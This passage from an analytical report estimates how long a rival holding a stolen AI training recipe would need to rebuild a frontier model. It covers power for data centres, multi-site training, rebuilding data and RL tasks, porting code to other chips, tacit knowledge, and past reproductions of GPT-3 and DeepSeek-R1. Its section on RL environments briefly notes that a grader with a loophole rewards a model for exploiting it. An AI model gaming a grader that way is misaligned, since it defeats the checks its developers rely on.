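| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |

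Utilities had indicated that powering xAI's first cluster would take years, so the company brought in mobile gas generators. Cleanview reports that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the peak, on a site whose original permit was for 15. The site had 150 megawatts of grid power by May 2025 and 300 megawatts once a second substation was complete. xAI then began removing the temporary turbines.

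Colossus 2 also began with an existing building, which dated from 2023 and covered a million square feet. xAI bought the site of an old Duke Energy plant just across the state line in Mississippi and installed turbines there to supply power. The first 110,000 chips came online less than eight months after land clearing began. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview counted about 59 temporary turbines at the Mississippi site, with a total capacity of 1.3 gigawatts, and the data centre still had no power from the grid.

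Electricity still constrains even this builder. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, plans to add 660,000 more GPUs this year and is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

### How long gigawatt sites take

The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Reaching full size can take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, including projected dates for unfinished sites.

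The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which proved too optimistic. Epoch AI's later estimates show the site well below a gigawatt in early April 2026 and above it in mid-June, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began. Microsoft's Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus may have been delayed as well. Epoch AI had expected Fayetteville to reach about a gigawatt in March 2026 and Prometheus in May, but neither was among the three largest sites in November, so each had less than 824 megawatts of IT power. Adding cooling at the usual factor for large cloud companies brings 824 megawatts to slightly under a gigawatt.

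OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is new construction. In August 2024 the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas plant there, and received it six days later. Crusoe ordered ten jet-engine turbines that December and another 19 the following June. By late September 2025, about 13 months after the permit application, satellite images suggested that two buildings were fully operational. For a rival that needs 80 megawatts, this first stage is a better comparison than the full one-gigawatt site.

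These dates could be wrong by months. Epoch AI infers them from occasional satellite images, permits and company statements. Its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. SemiAnalysis also notes a lag between a data centre opening and its GPUs running.

### Whether a newcomer could do the same

The Memphis sites depended on large existing buildings, turbines that xAI could get quickly, and a company willing to risk lawsuits. Buildings are probably still the easiest of these to find. Some old industrial sites also have a grid connection. The former Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI plans a data centre, already has a substation, according to Epoch AI. Local opposition can still be a problem, and Lordstown has since banned any more data centres.

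Turbines are harder to get than they were in 2024, partly because of xAI. It accounts for two-thirds of the order book of Solaris, which rents out turbines, and in April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines and related equipment. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts of data centres under construction by November, so it will want more turbines. Developers have begun looking for used ones, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*.

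The rival needs only a few turbines, however. Those still at Colossus 1 produce about 16.5 megawatts each, so five or six would power 28,000 Blackwell chips and four would power 20,000, with one or two more as spares. A well-funded buyer could probably find that many second-hand.

Permits may matter less for a single training run than for a permanent business. Mississippi's environmental regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, which is long enough for a three-month run. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes the exemption and, with the NAACP and Earthjustice, sued xAI in April 2026. In May the NAACP sought an emergency order to shut the turbines down, and xAI answered that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A court could stop a private rival halfway through its run, but a government could exempt its own project or take the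 power from existing customers.

| | Converted building, mobile turbines | New building, grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6–12 months (assumed) | 6–12 months (assumed) |
| Building and fit-out | 4–8 months | about 2 years |
| Power | a few months, if turbines are available | 2.5 years for transformers, 5 or more for some grid connections |
| Cluster ready | 6–12 months | 2.5 to more than 5 years |

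A newcomer that can match xAI's methods will probably need six months to a year to build a new training cluster, or longer if it has never run a large one. The slower route takes so long that the recipe would probably be out of date before training began.

If 20,000 chips are enough, new equipment takes just as long to arrive, but the rival is more likely to avoid the wait because many more places have 60 megawatts to spare than 300. A small cluster is also easier to hide. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will reach about 100 megawatts of IT power, and it finds smaller ones harder to detect.

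### Splitting the run among several sites

A rival that can't find 80 megawatts in one place could look for three sites with less than 30 megawatts each. Leading developers already train across data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between their sites are not public. Smaller blocks of chips may also be easier to rent. *CrossPipe* (2025) notes that a cloud customer often can't get a large number of GPUs in one region.

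The simplest way to train one model across several sites is to put a full copy at each site and combine the sites' results after every step. If two sites train a model with 500 billion weights and send two bytes per weight, each must send the other a terabyte per step. With DeepSeek's largest batch size, 28,000 Blackwell chips would take about ten seconds per step, so the link would have to carry 800 gigabits per second to avoid slowing the run. At 100 gigabits per second, each exchange would take 80 seconds and the run would be about eight times as slow, even if the chips kept calculating while the data moved.

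Modern optical fibre can carry 800 gigabits per second, so the rival would mainly need to lease fibre and buy equipment for each end. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that the United States has a lot of unused fibre, which might allow large cloud companies to train over much longer distances.

The rival could instead put the model's first layers at one site and the later ones at another. According to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), this usually needs much less traffic, because the sites exchange only the intermediate results for each token. But that traffic grows with the batch size. For a batch of 94 million tokens and a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, it is about three terabytes in each direction per step, three times as much as with the first method. Splitting by layers could still be better for a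 mixture-of-experts model, because the first method exchanges data for all the weights, not just the active ones.

Published experiments are too small to give a reliable estimate of how much splitting a frontier run across data centres would slow it down. *GeoPipe* (2025) used 64 Huawei chips in three data centres and reports that slow links substantially reduced training speed. *GeoTrain* (2026) simulated three sites with links of 0.5 to 100 gigabits per second. On the slowest links, its planning software put all the work at one site. With faster links it used more than one site, and at high enough speeds communication was no longer the bottleneck.

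SpaceX has had mixed results linking data centres into a single training cluster. It had trouble with network delays when it tried to link Colossus 1 to two campuses more than ten miles away (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). An ageing network and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse, and the company rented the site out. Light crosses ten miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the equipment probably caused more of the delay than the distance did. The newer sites use only Blackwell chips, and SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for its share offering, describes the Colossus 2 data centres in Memphis and Southaven as part of a single training cluster.

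RL is easier to split across sites than pretraining. A second site can generate attempts with its own copy of the model and send back text, which takes little bandwidth. It also needs the new weights after each update. Sending a terabyte of weights takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which is short compared with a long attempt that takes half an hour. In the RL-heavy example, RL accounts for nearly two-thirds of the GPU-hours, and when attempts are long, generating them takes most of that time. The rival could therefore do about half of all the work at other sites without very fast links.

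## What a written recipe leaves out

A rival with a recipe and a working cluster still needs the training text, the tasks for reinforcement learning (RL) and software that works on its own chips before it can start the run. It also needs people who know what to do when training goes wrong. An established AI developer has its own data, tasks, software and experienced staff, while a government building its first large model may have none of these.

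Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort the techniques worth protecting into three categories. Pretraining and training-time insights include architectures and data-cleaning methods. Post-training insights include RL from human feedback. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model run faster or answer better. Deployment techniques also affect training speed, because a model spends much of RL writing attempts at tasks, so a rival without fast generation software would train slowly. A training recipe could easily omit these techniques because they seem to matter only for serving customers.

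Their definition excludes raw datasets but includes the know-how for using them. One recipe can exist at once as code, documents and employees' memories. A spy can copy the code, steal the documents or get an employee to talk, but these probably won't yield the same information. Documents give the main settings, code specifies many details that nobody thought worth writing up, and developers remember what went wrong when they tried alternatives.

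### Rebuilding the data

A line such as "30 percent code" in a recipe gives the proportion of code in the training data but doesn't supply the data. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, gives an unusually full account of the company's data choices. For most of its training, the company's 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 was trained on a mix of 75 percent English web text, 12 percent text in other languages, 10 percent code and 3 percent mathematics. The playbook names the datasets, and anyone can download most of them. A closed developer's recipe might give only the name of an internal collection.

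The label "English web text" doesn't specify how the text was filtered. Hugging Face combined two filtered collections, one that helped on educational and scientific tests and another that improved common-sense reasoning. A rival that used the same percentages but a different filter could get a model with different strengths.

The right percentage can also depend on the data and the model. Earlier research had recommended 25 percent code, partly because it seemed to improve general reasoning. When Hugging Face tried that, scores on English tests fell significantly, so it cut the share to 10 percent. It kept the mathematics share at 3 percent because it had only 54 billion tokens of suitable text. The first stage was expected to take 8 to 9 trillion tokens, so even at that share the model would train on each document about five times. A rival with half as much mathematical text would have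 to use it about ten times or change the mix.

Some text is hard to obtain. A developer may have licensed archives from publishers or scanned printed books, and a rival would have to make its own deals or do its own scanning, although a rival that has just stolen a recipe may not worry much about licences. The developer may also have used its own earlier models to write synthetic text. A rival without those models could use an open-weight model or pay for access to a commercial one, but the resulting text would differ and might be worse.

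Human feedback is also data. If the developer paid people to compare thousands of answers, the recipe might include their instructions, but the rival would still have to collect the judgements. Using an existing model to compare the answers would be quicker, though the new model would then learn the existing model's preferences.

### Rebuilding the tasks for reinforcement learning

An RL environment for programming typically includes a task, a sandbox with the right files and software, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. A recipe might list the kinds of task and the number of each without including the environments themselves. If it calls for 5,000 environments and each takes an engineer four hours to build and check, the full set would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of work for ten engineers.

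AI models can write many environments, so the true figure could be much lower. Checking the environments is harder to skip, because a grader with a loophole rewards the model for exploiting it. An established developer already has a stock of environments and would only have to fill gaps. A new team could spend longer on environments than on training, but it can do this work while it waits for chips.

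### Moving the code to other chips

A developer that trains on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips tunes its code to them. A rival with Nvidia or Huawei chips has to rewrite the tuned parts, so even a complete copy of the code would not run well at first. The best recent measurements are for moves from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. Those moves are probably harder than moves to Nvidia because Huawei's software is less mature.

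Getting the code to run on a different kind of chip may be the easy part. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The team added an import that redirects ordinary Nvidia GPU calls to the Ascend chip, but they still had to rebuild the attention code and the fast code for mixture-of-experts layers, because the originals depended on software that doesn't work on Ascend. Tight memory also limited how they trained the model.

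*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much four small training jobs slowed down when moved from H100s to Huawei Ascend 910Cs. The first working versions took 2.8 times as long on average. The 910C has about 76 percent of the H100's peak speed, which would explain a factor of only 1.3. The remaining slowdown implies that the 910Cs reached a little under half the H100s' utilization.

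In a fifth job, training a small language model, the ported code took 563 seconds on the Huawei chips, compared with 128 seconds on the H100s. The main reason seems to be the compiler, software that merges many small operations into fewer large ones. It failed to produce a working version of the whole program on the Huawei chips. Without the compiler, the H100s took 338 seconds.

Different chips can also give different numbers, because they may add in a different order, approximate functions such as exponentials differently, or keep running totals to fewer digits. Such small differences are usually harmless. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares training a Ling 2.0 model on Nvidia's Hopper chips and on another type of GPU. The difference in loss fluctuated around zero and averaged within one-thousandth, which the developers judged too small to affect the result.

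Porting mistakes are more dangerous because they can look like rounding errors. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on thousands of chips in which the loss differed substantially between two hardware platforms, even though the engineers gave both the same weights, settings and data. The first loss value matched, so the forward pass was right, but the backward pass did not match. The engineers compared intermediate values and found that the software was inconsistently applying weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. A rival could copy that setting exactly from the recipe and still get the wrong result.

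RL adds another source of numerical mismatch, because one copy of the model generates the attempts and another is trained on them. The training software computes the ratio of the probabilities that the two copies give to each token, which should be exactly 1 if their weights are identical. In *RLAX* (2025), an RL system for TPUs, the ratio differed from 1 because the copies split up the work differently and therefore added numbers in a different order. A rival using other chips would have its own mismatch, and the original developer's fix might not help.

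These problems are solvable. Liu and colleagues at China Telecom and Huawei trained a model with over a trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices. To trace an error, they started with a tiny model on one chip, checked that it matched, and added chips and parameters until the error reappeared. A rival can do this before its main run, but it needs engineers who can find the fault.

### Skills that are not in the documents

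Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and pass on impersonally. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and perhaps nobody can. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. In AI training, tacit knowledge includes knowing how to recognise from the shape of a loss curve that something is wrong with the data.

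A classic study of what written instructions leave out is about the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. It cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he could find that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded learned from visits, telephone calls and people who changed jobs.

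One laboratory building a laser received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of their lasers worked. A telephone call might have saved the first laboratory six months.

Collins notes that most of the early articles were meant to claim priority, and that some scientists deliberately withheld details. Someone who stole a complete set of internal documents would therefore have more information than the articles gave. But the scientists who had built the laser did not fully understand it, so they could not have written down everything that mattered.

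In a later case, Western laboratories needed about twenty years to repeat Russian scientists' measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a bomb takes skills that nobody has written down.
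2. Even very detailed documents therefore leave out something the builder needs.
3. The builder can learn the missing skills from people who have them, or develop them again by trial and error.
4. Developing them again is, in principle, no easier than developing them the first time.

A country with only the documents should therefore need about as long as the original builders. Collins's interviews support the earlier steps of this argument, but not the claim that matters most for estimating a delay, that redeveloping a skill is no easier than developing it the first time.

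The Soviet bomb programme is the closest parallel to working from a stolen recipe. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and still took five years.

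The table uses dates from MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*.

| Country | Start of programme to first atomic test | First atomic test to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–1945) | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–1949) | 4 years |
| Britain | 5 years (1947–1952) | 5 years |
| France | 5 years (1955–1960) | 8 years |
| China | about 9 years (1955–1964) | 3 years |

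These figures don't isolate the effect of know-how. All five countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which took an enormous industrial effort, and the later programmes mostly had fewer resources. MacKenzie acknowledges both problems. He also notes that the designers who stressed the importance of their own judgement in interviews may have wanted to protect nuclear testing and their jobs.

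The main objection is that later builders know the thing works. They don't have to wonder whether to continue after a failure, and they can skip the approaches that the first team tried as insurance. The Soviet programme could concentrate on plutonium at first because the Americans had shown that a plutonium bomb would explode. The Livermore laboratory once asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Dave Dobson, thought that knowing a bomb could work was their big advantage over the first designers, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they didn't have to build the bomb. The hydrogen bomb dates also fit the objection, since three of the four later countries were faster than the United States.

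For AI, the objection seems stronger than the original argument. A recipe shows which combination of methods worked at full size, so a rival can skip most of the search. An experienced rival also has much of the tacit know-how from training its own models. A new team is closer to the British and Soviet bomb builders, except that it doesn't have to build a chip industry if it can buy chips. The team would have to learn by making mistakes on a run that costs well over $100 million.

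### Judgement during a training run

Some problems take experience to handle, such as a sudden jump in the loss. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* collects curves from real runs. In one experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model recovered quickly from several huge spikes. A 104-billion-parameter model started to recover from a spike and then got steadily worse. An engineer watching the first few hours has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy of the weights or change a setting. If the run doesn't recover, waiting wastes the whole cluster's time.

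Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3 shows how much can go wrong even for an experienced team. The run used 384 H100s for nearly a month, and it slowed sharply within hours of starting. The full 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled the shared storage, which the smaller test datasets had never done. Moving the data to each machine helped, but the slowdowns continued. The team then found that the software feeding text to the model built an index that grew with the planned number of steps, so short tests had barely shown the problem.

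After the team replaced that software, the loss became noisier. Someone remembered a bug from a few years earlier in which the software had not shuffled the text properly, and the same or a similar problem turned out to be the cause. Nothing in SmolLM3's recipe would have helped them find it.

The most expensive problem appeared after a trillion tokens. The loss was still falling and looked normal, but the model was doing worse on tests than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. Hugging Face traced this to a random seed accidentally shared by two chips. Each layer was split between the two chips, so its halves started with related weights. Engineers found the fault within a day of noticing the gap, because they had already tested nearly everything else. They restarted training from the beginning, since continuing would probably have produced a model no better than the old one at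 almost twice the cost.

The restart threw away about 9 percent of the planned training, close to the 10 percent that the earlier estimate allowed for wasted work by an experienced team. A team with nothing to compare against might have trained on the full 11 trillion tokens before learning that the model was weak. The original developer's test scores at each stage could therefore be one of the most valuable things in a leak, because a rival that had never trained such a model could use them to see that its copy was falling behind.

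The seed problem also shows why small tests can mislead. Hugging Face's tests had the same fault, and their results made sense when compared with one another. Hugging Face found the fault only by training a smaller model both with and without splitting the layers.

### How much playbooks and AI agents can replace

Once a team publishes an account like this, part of its tacit know-how becomes explicit, and anyone can now check the seeds before a run. Public training software puts more of that know-how into code. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which the developers of Kimi K2 used, has about 93,000 lines of code in its core. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with such tools and enough chips could pretrain a model like Llama 3. Later stages of training are becoming easier to follow too, and Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes one researcher working through them in weeks on a single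 machine.

But Hugging Face also writes that every run brings new surprises and that teams improve mainly by training often. Its playbook covers a model of 3 billion parameters, so readers can learn little from it about faults that appear only on tens of thousands of chips. AI training also changes at least as fast as nuclear weapons design, and a weapons designer told MacKenzie about trying to write a secret textbook on that subject and giving up because the knowledge kept changing.

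AI coding agents can already do some of the engineering. Chen and colleagues gave the slow Huawei versions of their training jobs to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With up to eight hours of tuning per job, the agent cut the average time on the four jobs from 2.8 times that of the H100s to 1.5 times. At those ratios, replacing 70,000 H100s would take 196,000 Huawei chips before tuning and 105,000 after. A real cluster would probably do worse, because these jobs used at most eight chips and involved no communication between machines.

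The agent did much better with guidance. In 12 hours on the small language model, it cut the training time from 563 seconds to 419 on its own. When it could see how Nvidia's compiled version rearranged the calculations, and followed a set method for tuning the Huawei code, it cut the time to 283 seconds. A rival whose stolen code was for TPUs would need an equally good reference to get the same help.

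Tuning for speed suits an agent because each trial takes minutes and timing it shows whether a change worked. Deciding whether to abandon a run after a trillion tokens is much harder to learn by trial and error, because each attempt takes days and a frontier developer may make only a few such decisions a year. METR found limits in AI's own contributions to training at Anthropic, so a new team would probably still need experienced people for these decisions.

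## Attempts to rebuild models from published recipes

Nobody is publicly known to have retrained a frontier model from a stolen recipe. The closest evidence comes from teams that tried to match a famous model using what its developer had published. Teams seldom write up failures, so the reported attempts make rebuilding look easier than it is. But developers also leave details out of their papers, so a rival with internal documents should do better than these teams.

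### Two attempts at GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, but kept the weights and training text private. Meta set out to match it with a model of the same size, OPT-175B. Its researchers took the architecture and most of the hyperparameters from OpenAI's paper and assembled their own training text from public collections (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022).

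Meta's researchers trained OPT-175B on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they estimate that it restarted automatically at least 70 more times. The loss also diverged repeatedly, and they usually responded by lowering the learning rate and going back to an earlier copy of the weights. At one point they tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back. They note that papers generally leave out such changes, probably because testing the effect of each one would cost too much.

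Meta also released a 114-page logbook of the run. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood estimates that the cluster was training 52 to 59 percent of the time. At 55 percent, a run that would take 29 days without interruption takes 53. By 2024, Meta kept the much larger Llama 3.1 cluster training more than 90 percent of the time. Better hardware and software explain some of the improvement, but much of it probably came from practice.

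Meta tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. On the remaining three, both model families gave erratic results.

A large research collaboration trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French government supercomputer. The run took three and a half months on 384 A100s. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the team considered copying an existing architecture exactly but adopted some newer ideas instead, and trained the model on text in many languages. On HELM, a broad set of English tests, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and less accurate than OPT.

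BLOOM's final run went smoothly, with one or two chip failures a week and a single jump in the loss. An earlier trial with 104 billion parameters, run on older chips, had diverged beyond recovery. The team suspected the number format, float16, which can't represent very large numbers. The problem disappeared when the team switched to BF16, which the A100 also supports and which has a much wider range. A written recipe would have specified the right format.

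These two runs give a rough check on the utilization a new team might reach. By the 6ND rule, OPT's chips averaged about 20 percent of their peak speed over the whole period, including the time lost to restarts, and BLOOM's averaged about 32 percent. The earlier estimate for a team training its first large model used 25 percent, which is between these two figures.

The same estimate put the new team's total cost at 1.7 times that of its final run, which may allow too little for tests and failed starts. Zhang, Roller and colleagues put OPT's total cost at roughly twice that of the final run, once they included experiments, smaller models and downtime. BLOOM's final run accounted for about 37 percent of the project's emissions, which implies a total 2.7 times that of the final run. At that ratio, a new team's run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $600 million in all, rather than the $382 million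 estimated earlier. But part of the extra went on smaller models and design experiments, most of which a rival with a complete recipe could skip.

### Why the copies fell short

In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, Yang (2023) counts OPT and BLOOM as failures because neither matched the results in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper across a wide range of tasks. Yang attributes much of this to data. OpenAI trained a classifier to remove low-quality web pages but published neither the classifier nor the filtered text. The OPT and BLOOM teams did not filter their data this way. OPT's text still contained many duplicates, and BLOOM's relied too heavily on academic datasets.

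The training collections also differed in size. By Yang's figures, GPT-3 and OPT both trained on 300 billion tokens, but GPT-3 drew them from a collection of 500 billion and OPT from one of 180 billion, so OPT trained on the average document about 1.7 times.

Yang also blames OPT's troubled training run, with its many changes of settings. BLOOM's run was far smoother, yet BLOOM did worse than OPT on HELM, which is evidence against this being the main explanation. However, BLOOM also had to learn many languages, so the comparison isn't clean. BLOOM's team also added an extra normalisation step to keep training stable, even though its own tests showed that the step made the model worse. It later acknowledged that BF16 might have made the step unnecessary. Someone from a team that had already trained such a model might have known this.

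A team can do well without OpenAI's data, as Google did with PaLM. Yang counts PaLM as a success and credits its filtered text and several adjustments that kept training stable. But PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on more than twice as many tokens as GPT-3, so Google also used much more compute than a faithful copy of GPT-3 would have needed.

### How long others took to match GPT-3

OPT came two years after GPT-3, but training it took only two months. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examines the rest of the delay.

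| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 2020 | May 2022 |
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost of the whole project | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The costs are estimates, and those for GPT-3 could be wrong by a factor of three. Meta spent about an eighth as much as OpenAI on the whole project. That is close to the earlier estimate that copying a model costs an experienced rival about a tenth of the original developer's research spending, but much of Meta's saving came from newer chips. An A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the chips OpenAI used.

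Rethink Priorities finds that limited access to compute slowed other developers the most, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced engineers. Data and algorithmic insights mattered much less. The apparent contradiction with Yang arises because the case studies cover what stopped most organisations from building a model like GPT-3 at all, while Yang examines why the models that others did build were worse.

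Skill and money could partly substitute for each other. With a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI labs could have copied GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford more failed attempts and less efficient training, and would need only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, openly tried to copy GPT-3 but did not succeed, and trained a 20-billion-parameter model instead.

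Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind, which already had the chips, engineers and data, had a better model called Gopher. According to the case studies, leading labs like DeepMind had lacked the knowledge that such a large model would be worth building. Seven months is a better guide than two years to how fast these labs could follow.

Even 23 months may be too short for a true copy. The case studies count OPT as a successful replication because its scores were close to GPT-3's, but many people who used both models found OPT noticeably worse. Cottier has since said that OPT probably shouldn't have counted. But OpenAI kept improving the GPT-3 models it sold, so some of those users were comparing OPT with a newer model than the one Meta had tried to match.

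Later cases were faster. According to Epoch AI, it took a small academic team with limited public information seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies, including DeepSeek, produced their own reasoning models within months.

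### Repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on its training. The paper named the reinforcement learning (RL) method, GRPO, and described simple rewards for correct answers. But DeepSeek did not release the training data or the detailed settings, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model.

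DeepSeek had also tried its method on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The trained model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems. About eight weeks later, *DAPO* (2025) described an attempt by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University to reproduce this result. Starting from the same open weights, the team reached only 30 percent with plain GRPO.

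GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem, 16 in this case. A checker gives each answer a score *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

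The team studied what was going wrong and added remedies one at a time:

| Version of the method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38% |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% |
| + give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + replace problems that are too easy or too hard | 50% |
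| DeepSeek's result | 47% |

The first remedy deals with long answers. By default, an answer that exceeded the length limit counted as wrong even if its reasoning was sound, so training discouraged good reasoning. The third remedy replaces this sudden penalty with one that starts at about 16,000 tokens and grows until the limit of about 20,000.

The second remedy raises a limit in GRPO, which normally stops rewarding a word once its probability has risen by 20 percent in one round of updates, so a word with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a word at 90 percent can become almost certain. With this limit, the model soon settled on a few ways of answering and stopped exploring others. Raising the limit to 28 percent kept its answers more varied.

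Plain GRPO also averages the loss within each answer before averaging across the group, so each token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

The last remedy added the most. When all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened with more and more problems as the model improved, so the team's software discarded them and drew new ones until the batch was full. With all five remedies, the model beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps.

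The difference between 30 and 50 percent is unusually good evidence that missing details can matter a great deal. The same team apparently used the same problems and starting weights throughout, so a lack of data or skill cannot explain it. DeepSeek may have used different remedies, but a few sentences would be enough to describe any of these five. A rival with DeepSeek's internal notes could have avoided most of the search.

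*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) complicates this conclusion. Its team also started from Qwen2.5-32B, but used plain PPO, an older method than GRPO. Their model beat DeepSeek's on AIME 2024 and two other tests after a tenth as many steps, though not necessarily with a tenth of the compute, since steps can differ in the amount of work they involve. The ByteDance team had found that plain PPO made its model's answers too uniform, just as plain GRPO did. Evidently a method's success also depends on other settings, and more than one combination works, so a rival who lacks some of the original details may still find a different one that does.

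Other groups repeated the method on a smaller scale. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions TinyZero, a Berkeley project that produced some of the same reasoning behaviour with about 300 lines of core code and very little hardware. Another team reached 43.3 percent on AIME 2024 with a model of about 7 billion parameters.

All these teams began with somebody else's pretrained weights. Their speed shows that the RL method is easy to copy, at least for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A rival retraining a frontier model would first have to pretrain it, and would need RL tasks for much more than mathematics.

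### Copying R1 from its own answers

Many attempts to reproduce R1 relied on distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek itself had fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. It didn't publish the examples, but anyone could run R1 and collect more. Zhang, Deng and colleagues compare the results, including these for models with 32 billion parameters:

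| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 80,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Two of the three outside projects matched DeepSeek, one of them with a tenth as many examples. LIMO reached most of DeepSeek's performance with 817 carefully chosen examples, some from other models and from people. For this stage, missing data was easy to replace as long as the original model was available to write more. A rival with only a recipe could not do this unless the developer sold access to the model.

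Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) is the most ambitious of these projects. It set out to repeat DeepSeek's work in three steps: distil R1 into smaller models, repeat the RL method without demonstrations, and carry out the whole sequence from a base model to a finished reasoning model. The team announced in May 2025 that it had finished the first step, about four months after starting. A year later, the project's page listed no further milestones. This is consistent with the idea that copying a model's answers is easier than repeating its training, though the team may have moved on because other groups had published working RL methods by then.

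Hugging Face's 7-billion-parameter version scored 52.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's. It also scored slightly higher on science questions and programming, but lower on another mathematics test, with 89.0 percent against 93.5.

Hugging Face also retested DeepSeek's released models and couldn't always reproduce the published scores. The largest scored 63 percent on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 70. The weights were identical, so the difference came entirely from testing. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and DeepSeek hadn't said how many answers it averaged for each test. A gap of a few points between an original model and a copy may therefore come from testing alone. Matching scores can also mislead, because several of the public training sets contained problems from MATH-500, a test that many of these projects used to measure success.

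### When everything is public

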